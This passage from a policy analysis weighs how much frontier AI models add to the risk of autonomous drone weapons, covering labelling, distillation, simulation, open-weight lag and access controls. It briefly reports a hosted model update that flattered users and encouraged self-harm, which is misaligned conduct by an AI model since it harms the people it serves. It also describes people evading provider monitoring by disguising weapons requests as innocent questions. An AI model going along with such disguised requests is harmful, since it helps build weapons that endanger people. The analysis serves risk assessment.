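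Holder concludes that the model probably could not design a complete drone controller by itself, mainly because it lost track during long pieces of work. Most of the tasks had taken Holder an hour or two, so they were small parts of a real engineering project. They also had clear criteria for success, which let a model try again until it met them. Someone developing a drone to cope with bad weather and damaged equipment has no such criteria and may not know what to test.

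A hobby project from 5 December 2026 shows how much other software can surround a model. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) had Claude direct a toy drone around a room until it found a picture on the wall. Each step took about 9 seconds, including 5.6 seconds of processing by Claude. A separate program estimated distances and blocked any move that would end within 35 centimetres of an obstacle it had detected. Another checked whether the drone had found the picture.

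Gorpynich reports no success rate, and the picture didn't move. The drone also depended on a nearby laptop and a connection to Claude. A capable programmer built the system with some help from Claude, so it is better evidence of what a skilled hobbyist can now build than of what a beginner could.

### Labelling and generating images

A large vision model can suggest labelled boxes for a picture and leave a person to correct them. Suppose the seal charity has 3,000 photographs, and a volunteer needs 40 seconds to label each one but only 10 seconds to check a model's suggestions. The total falls from 33 hours to about 8, a saving of a few days' work. At the same rates, the model would save about 42,000 hours on 5 million frames, or 21 years of one person's work.

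In 2022, the Avengers team wanted models to help its labellers, but it needed labelled footage to train those models. CSIS reports that no commercial product at the time could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. Today's general-purpose models could make the first round of labelling easier, at least for broad classes such as "truck".

Frontier models still make many mistakes with difficult aerial images. *AirCopBench* tested 40 multimodal models with more than 14,600 questions about what groups of drones saw in poor conditions. The best model scored 24.38% below humans on average. Answering questions is a different task from drawing boxes, but a model that misreads a scene is likely to label it badly too. A detector trained on those labels can learn the same mistakes. If the large model overlooks small, distant vehicles, for example, the detector learns to treat them as background.

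A careful person has to check the labels, and someone who can't tell two types of vehicle apart won't notice when the model confuses them. Developers can already get free help from volunteers and from downloadable models such as Meta's SAM. A frontier model might handle unusual descriptions better, but the advantage is small for common classes.

Developers can also generate pictures. Software like that used for video games can draw a three-dimensional scene and label it exactly, because it placed every object. An image generator can produce a picture from a written description, but a person or program must then label it. Either method can supply examples of objects that rarely appear in photographs. But the detector may learn details peculiar to generated pictures, such as unnaturally clean edges, and do worse on real ones.

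Holder's arrow task comes closest to testing a frontier model's help with computer-generated images. Opus 4.6 had to fine-tune an open-weight vision-language model on such images until the smaller model could tell which way an arrow pointed. Opus inspected the images, confirmed that the original model couldn't do the task, ran the training, fixed an error and received full marks. Holder ran the task only once with each model because it was expensive.

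The arrows were easy to see, and Holder had already written the program that generated the pictures. The task is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could manage a training run, but much weaker evidence that generated pictures of vehicles would prepare a detector for mud, smoke and camouflage. Software for making such pictures is widely available, so a frontier model would mainly save its user time setting up scenes.

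### Transferring ability to a smaller model

Distillation means training a small model, called the student, to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. In a common form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct labels. For a given picture, the training process reduces:

(1 − λ) × (error against the correct label) + λ × (difference from the teacher's probabilities)

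The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the teacher's output in training. Suppose a photograph used to train a birdwatching app is labelled "robin". The teacher might assign probabilities of 70% to robin, 25% to redstart and 5% to sparrow. Unlike the label, these probabilities show that the bird looks more like a redstart than a sparrow, so the student can learn more from each picture.

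Distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's output, could be an important way around limits on access to frontier models, because the student is an ordinary file that its owner can put on a drone. In its advice to frontier developers, GovAI cites the risk of "adversarial distillation" by rivals.

A hosted frontier model is an awkward teacher for a small detector, though. If it returns only text, the customer gets its final answer but not its probabilities for every class, and distillation becomes much the same as automatic labelling, with the same mistakes. A developer who downloads an open-weight teacher can read all its probabilities and intermediate features, so a somewhat weaker open-weight model could be the better teacher.

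The student's size also limits what it can learn from a frontier model. A detector with 10 million parameters may learn to separate robins from redstarts, but it can't learn to plan a search or interpret a complicated order as a frontier model can. A student with several billion parameters could learn more, so distillation is a greater concern for the vision-language models that larger drones can carry than for YOLO detectors.

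There is little public evidence on how much a frontier teacher improves any model small enough for a drone. For a narrow task, the free alternative is to fine-tune a detector directly on labelled pictures, as Ukrainian developers already do. A frontier model that has had no examples of a new type of decoy is also no better placed than the student to recognise it, so it can't teach the student to do so.

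### Testing in simulation

A simulator calculates how a drone would move and what its camera would see, so developers can test software without risking equipment. A coding agent can write the test scenes, run them, look for patterns in the failures and fix the software without its user having to supervise.

Developers need to run many tests because a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a delivery drone fails to land safely in 1% of gardens. The chance that it passes 299 randomly chosen tests in a row is 0.99 to the power of 299, or about 5%. A developer therefore needs roughly 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At ten minutes a flight, this would take about 50 hours of flying. A simulator can run many flights at once and faster than real time.

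The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the gardens where the drone will land. If the simulator has no washing lines, 300 perfect landings in it don't show that the drone will avoid one. Drone-Bench shows both the benefit and the limit of simulation. Andon Labs recreated its tasks in software so that it could repeat them quickly. Fable 5 built its own simple simulation for one task and used it to find mistakes before submitting its program, but the simulation didn't match the real test closely, and the real flight still ended at the wall.

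Simulation software and some of the tests are freely available. Middle East AI News' *UAE researchers release 50,000 drone scenario LLM benchmark* describes UAVBench, a public collection of 50,000 drone flight scenarios that researchers generated with a language model and then checked for safety. It tests how language models reason about flights, so it doesn't measure whether a detector can find a vehicle in fog. But it shows that someone with access to a model can use it to write a large set of tests and publish them for people who have no access.

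A frontier model is more useful for diagnosing a failure, because a drone that misses its landing point may have a fault in its camera settings, position estimate or steering program. An expert can usually narrow this down, but a beginner may not know these are separate possibilities and so could get more from the model's advice, if it is right.

### Saving an expert's time and helping a novice

A model saves time for an expert, who would probably have finished the project anyway, and gives a novice a chance of finishing at all. Burke, Holder and Gorpynich each knew enough to recognise a bad answer, so their results are mainly evidence of time saved. The Project Fetch volunteers were new to robots but skilled at programming, so their results don't show what someone with neither skill would achieve.

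MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, followed Joshua Lynch, an Air Force cadet who had never written a program. Lynch worked with three chatbots for three months, hoping to give a battlefield team software with target recognition and autonomous strikes. The models' limitations and a lack of time led Lynch to settle for a prototype that processes documents such as maps and mission plans.

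The prototype worked, but Lynch did not notice that it was sending documents to an outside AI service instead of processing them on the computer. That is a serious fault for military documents. An experienced programmer might have found the fault by reading the code, and the laboratory says that checking code remains a bottleneck. Lynch mostly used chatbots in a web browser. A coding agent that can run and test its own code might have got further, but Lynch would still have lacked the knowledge to judge the result.

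*AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes freelance reporter Matt Smith's months of trying to build an autonomous attack drone with help from popular chatbots. Smith had object recognition and tracking running on a small computer within a day. The physical construction went badly, even with hired experts, and the chatbots couldn't tell that a wire was in the wrong place. On its first autonomous flight, the drone followed a programmed route and then crashed, and Smith never had a working weapon.

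One person's failure doesn't show that others would fail, and someone with experience of building model aircraft might have avoided the problems that delayed Smith. Smith's quick success with the software also doesn't show what the chatbots added. Free detectors and trackers are made to recognise and follow objects, and there was no comparison with a beginner who had the same computer but only ordinary tutorials.

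Holder considers help for novices a real risk but not the main one. Holder thinks the necessary knowledge fits into a few hundred lines of well-documented code, and that a determined person could have built such a system in 2022. That is a good argument against treating AI as the source of the ability, but AI may still make a difference, because many people give up on projects that a determined person would finish. If a model turns months of learning to program into a day, more of them may get as far as Smith did.

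The second Fetch test suggests that this is already happening with some software tasks, since the person only had to connect the robot and approve commands. But that person was an Anthropic researcher, and the robot was already assembled and working. Smith's main difficulty was building a working machine.

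## Weighing the added risk for states, armed groups and individuals

Someone who finishes a drone project with a frontier model's help might also have finished it with an open-weight model, or with tutorials and more patience. Marginal risk is only the risk that the frontier model adds beyond those alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The paper applies them to the risk a developer adds by publishing a model's weights. For drones, the detectors are already public, so the risk to estimate is what a hosted frontier model adds. The same steps apply because the analyst chooses the baseline.

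1. Identify the threat. Say who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning what those people can already do without the model. For drones this includes free detectors, basic trackers and flying by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as jammers, nets, decoys and laws on explosives.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The model might let people do something new, or overwhelm a defence that used to work.
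5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They conclude only that none of the six shows an added risk by itself, not that the studies were wrong.

They also worked through two cases. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk from open models low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because the new tools let people without any skill make images that had long been possible with Photoshop. For drones, too, a free alternative does not reduce the added risk to zero if few people know how to use it.

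The finding on software flaws depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. CyberScoop reported that by September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. This suggests that an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date within three years, although Anthropic's evidence concerns its own hosted models and so doesn't refute a finding about open ones.

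### A calculation with invented numbers

Added risk can be written as a subtraction:

added risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

The expected harm from drone projects over a year is the number of projects multiplied by the chance that each one works, the number of weeks the result is in use, and the harm it does per week. All the numbers in this table are invented. Where two figures appear, the first is without the frontier model and the second is with it.

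| | One state | Armed groups | Lone individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects in a year | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a project works | 95%, 95% | 10%, 15% | 0.1%, 0.3% |
| Weeks in use that year | 26, 30 | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| Units of harm per week | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected harm | 2,470, 2,850 | 100, 150 | 5, 15 |
| Added risk | 380 | 50 | 10 |
| Increase | 15% | 50% | 200% |

The model triples the risk from individuals and raises the risk from the state by 15%, yet the state accounts for most of the added harm. Readers could therefore draw different conclusions from the same table, depending on whether they worry about total harm or new kinds of attacker.

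The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If easier software leads 2,000 individuals to try instead of 1,000, their expected harm with the frontier model is 30 units and the added risk is 25 instead of 10. If an open-weight model would already have raised the armed groups' chance of success to 14%, their expected harm without the frontier model is 140 units, and the frontier model adds 10 instead of 50.

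"Harm" is also hard to define for a state. A drone that destroys an invader's artillery may save more lives than it takes, so the figure should subtract the harm prevented. People will disagree about that depending on which side they support.

### What a model can't supply

Attackers of the same type vary, though the table treats them as uniform. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that AI developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes six attributes for describing them: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. Zhang designed the list for hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it fits drones well enough.

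A language model can make up for some missing technical skill and subject knowledge, and it can save time. It can do little about the other three. A state has all six and a lone individual may have only time, so the same model should help them in quite different ways.

### States

A state that already produces drones has engineers, test ranges and recent footage. Russia, for example, has made considerable progress with drones without leading in AI. CSIS reports that the government is not trying to compete at the AI frontier. Its plans focus on training and manufacturing, with a target of 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, and production of around 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year. Private drone schools put operators in direct contact with engineers, who can then fix what fails at the front.

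These are only targets, and Russia's national AI strategy states that the country has limited access to advanced computing. Russia may therefore be neglecting frontier AI partly out of necessity. But it still built the V2U and mass-produced the Molniya, so a frontier model was almost certainly not required for either.

Speed is the more likely gain. Suppose one army changes its decoys every eight weeks, and the other needs four weeks to update its detectors. The detectors work well for four weeks in every eight. If a coding model cuts the update to three weeks, the detectors work well for five, which is 25% more. An extra week is useful in a war, but the model can save it only if engineers were spending that week on software rather than waiting for footage.

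States are also the attackers best able to get around an access limit. An intelligence service can open accounts in other countries, and a government can buy the servers needed to run the largest open-weight models privately.

### Armed groups

Armed groups already kill people with drones. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key role when Islamic State West Africa Province attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in late October 2025. Confirmed cases of such groups using AI guidance on drones are hard to find in news coverage. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because confirming a case would require someone to recover the onboard computer and publish what was on it, which has rarely happened even in Ukraine.

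In the best-documented attempt to get this kind of help from a frontier model, people in northern Yemen used Claude to try to develop advanced missiles, according to El Deeb's (2026) Associated Press report, *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*. They tested a guided rocket, and the test failed. Anthropic knows this because the users came back to ask Claude why. The company blocked the accounts and says the users never fielded a working device.

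The case supports part of the argument that armed groups gain from guidance. These users could build and launch something, and afterwards they wanted a diagnosis from the model, the kind of help that manuals and forums give least reliably. They also chose a hosted model from a company that bans weapons work, when they could have downloaded one that nobody monitors. Perhaps they found Claude better or more convenient.

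The case is much weaker evidence of how much the model added. Nobody knows how far the same people would have got without it, and the rocket failed. The block also came late, after they had already reached a flight test. The subtitle of GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026) calls the case "a New Pathway to Missile Proliferation", which is a strong description of one failed launch. It also names the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the area, but Anthropic did not identify the users.

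Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told the Associated Press that it would be "unreasonable and illogical" for the movement to rely on open sources, given its own production capabilities. This denial is self-interested, but a group with its own weapons industry or a state supplier can obtain guidance technology without asking a chatbot. A frontier model would help a group more if it had money and explosives but no sponsor and few engineers.

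Anthropic (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven kinds of misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities, sees the cases as a sign that AI's skill at coding and data analysis carries over to targeting and weapons work. The cases do show that people are trying to use AI for such work, but a company can only count the attempts it notices, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how common such attempts are.

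### Individuals

A lone individual has the most to learn and so could gain the most from patient, competent advice, but a model can't supply most of what an individual lacks. Matt Smith, a reporter who tried to build an attack drone with help from chatbots, failed at the hardware, not the software. Explosives are a separate obstacle, and police and licensing rules can restrict them whatever software is available.

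Automatic guidance may also matter less to an individual than to an army. If nobody is jamming the radio link, a person can fly the drone by hand, and the vision model adds little. The model would add more if an attacker wanted to use more drones than one person can fly.

The uncertainty here is mostly about how many people would try. Even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, a very large number of attempts can still pose a serious risk. Nobody knows the chance of success or the number of attempts.

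A trial could safely measure part of the added risk. Researchers could ask novices to make a drone follow a hiker, and randomly assign them to work with no AI, a good open-weight model, or a frontier model. The difference in success rates between the last two groups would approximate the added risk, at least for the software. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group, whereas Project Fetch had eight people in total.

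### How much time a restriction buys

If an open-weight model will soon match today's best hosted model, restricting the hosted model only delays misuse. Several researchers have estimated the delay by comparing benchmark scores.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October, estimates a longer lag for cybersecurity.

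| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open model overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open model, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Average for the best open models overall | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The lag varies from release to release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. Raschka puts several earlier flagship models two to six months behind at launch. These figures all describe past lags. No open model has yet matched Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the index with 368, so nobody can say how long its lead will last.

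None of the estimates measures drone engineering. A general index combines many abilities unrelated to robots. Cybersecurity may be somewhat closer, because it involves long programming tasks, but a hacking agent can usually find out within seconds whether its attempt worked. Someone adjusting a drone may have to wait for a test flight, and the fault may be in the hardware, such as a loose wire.

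Restricting access to a closed model also delays people only on tasks that it can do and the best open model can't. Fine-tuning a detector to recognise trucks is already routine, so open models don't lag behind on that task. If neither model can diagnose a badly mounted camera, restricting the closed one makes no difference there either. The lag matters for tasks between these extremes, such as combining several working parts into a reliable system, but no published benchmark has measured it for those tasks.

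Multiplying the added risk per year by the length of a delay in years gives a rough estimate of the harm the delay avoids. In the invented table, the frontier model adds 50 units of harm a year through armed groups, so a delay of 93 days avoids about 13 units and a delay of six and a half months avoids about 27. If companies restrict each new model in turn, they avoid harm each time, because attackers always work with abilities that are some months old.

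How much three months helps defenders depends on what they can do in that time. A software company can repair many flaws in three months, but a city can't protect every fuel depot from drones that quickly. At the front, both sides keep changing their equipment and may adapt several times in three months.

The Yemen case shows how quickly a restriction can lose its effect. Raschka's dates imply that no publicly available closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before 1 September. The misuse that Anthropic disrupted ended in August, and nearly all of it involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anyone can now download a model that scores higher on this index than the ones those people used.

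Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB even at 4 bits each, so an individual who wants to run it would normally have to rent a server or use a company that hosts the model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such companies know which models they run, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. The practical lag is therefore probably longer for an individual than for a state.

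Restricting access to hosted models could also slow the development of open models, if rivals train them partly on a hosted model's answers. Anthropic counts this kind of training, known as distillation, among the misuse it disrupted.

### Small steps and moving baselines

Marginal risk has an awkward property when models improve gradually. Suppose ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 2% of its previous value. The total increase is:

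1.02¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.22, or 22%

If ten models each raise a 10% chance by a relative 2%, it becomes 12.2%, although no single model adds an alarming amount. The same calculation applies within one project if ten steps must all succeed and a model makes each of them 2% more likely to.

Compounding has limits, however. Time savings add up instead of multiplying, so cutting 2% from each of ten stages cuts 2% from the total time. A single hard step can also limit the overall chance of success. If an individual has a 1% chance of obtaining explosives, perfect help with every other step cannot raise the overall chance above 1%.

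The more serious problem is the choice of baseline. If each of ten successive models increases risk by 2%, an assessor who compares each one only with its predecessor will never report the combined increase of 22%. Competing companies can make the same error at a single point in time. If two companies have equally capable models, each can conclude that restricting its own would achieve nothing because attackers could use the other's, even though restrictions by both might achieve a good deal. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need shared baselines, which are often difficult to establish.

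Comparing every new model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2022, would show the total change since then. But it would also attribute to the newest model risk that no decision about that model can remove, because the free detectors and language models already released can't be withdrawn. A company deciding whether to restrict its next model needs to compare it with what people could use instead, while a government asking whether AI is making drone attacks easier needs the comparison with the fixed date. An assessment could give both figures, and Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline.

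### Costs to defenders and lawful users

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so an analyst could follow all six steps and still recommend a restriction that does more harm than good. If a safeguard takes up an hour for each of 10,000 lawful drone developers, the total is about five years of one person's working time.

Model-level controls may also burden legitimate users more than armed groups. If a hosted model refuses an armed group's request, the group can switch to whichever open model works best. An American defence firm may not have that choice because of the concern GovAI raises about Chinese models, and a mountain rescue team may have nobody who can run a large model.

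How much legitimate users lose depends on what a company blocks. A rescue team loses nothing if the company blocks help with fire-control software, but it would lose a lot if the company blocked all help with tracking people from the air. Rescue and targeting software share much of their code, so companies can't fully separate the two uses, though vetting customers can help.

### The case that controls on models are irrelevant here

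Even if every hosted model correctly identified and refused every request connected with weapons, the Molniya's homing system and the V2U's reported copy of YOLOv5 would still run. Terminal guidance, the source of the largest reported improvement, would work as before. No company could have switched off the software on the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia.

States that might want a frontier model's help can instead use their own engineers and open models. Individuals mostly fail at the hardware. Armed groups can describe a weapon to the model as a wildlife camera, or wait about three months for the next free model. On this view, the useful controls are on explosives, components and the conduct of armies, and attention to chatbots is a distraction.

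This argument is very strong for recognition and steering. It is weaker for engineering help, because it depends on people switching to another tool when they can. The users in Yemen had free alternatives and still went to Claude, even after their test failed.

### The case that they still matter

Using a hosted model leaves a record with the company that runs it. Anthropic says it used what it learned from the disrupted operations to improve its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. A warning that someone in northern Yemen has tested a guided rocket is valuable even if they then download an open model.

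Small obstacles can also matter when many people are involved. Photoshop existed long before image generators, yet the number of fake sexual images grew when making them became easy. A model that works in a browser reaches people who would never set up a server. Most of them are harmless, and most of the rest would fail, but with the invented numbers in the table, a tiny rise in the success rate triples the risk from this group.

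Keeping a model's weights private also lets a company change course later. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's releases from 2025. When an update to the hosted GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. It is too late to keep small detectors private, but companies can still keep the models that might one day coordinate large numbers of drones on their own servers, and restrict them later if evidence of the risk grows.

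The value of all this depends on how well the monitoring works. The Yemen accounts stayed open long enough for their users to build and launch a rocket, and a careful engineer who split the work into innocent-looking questions might have kept access longer.
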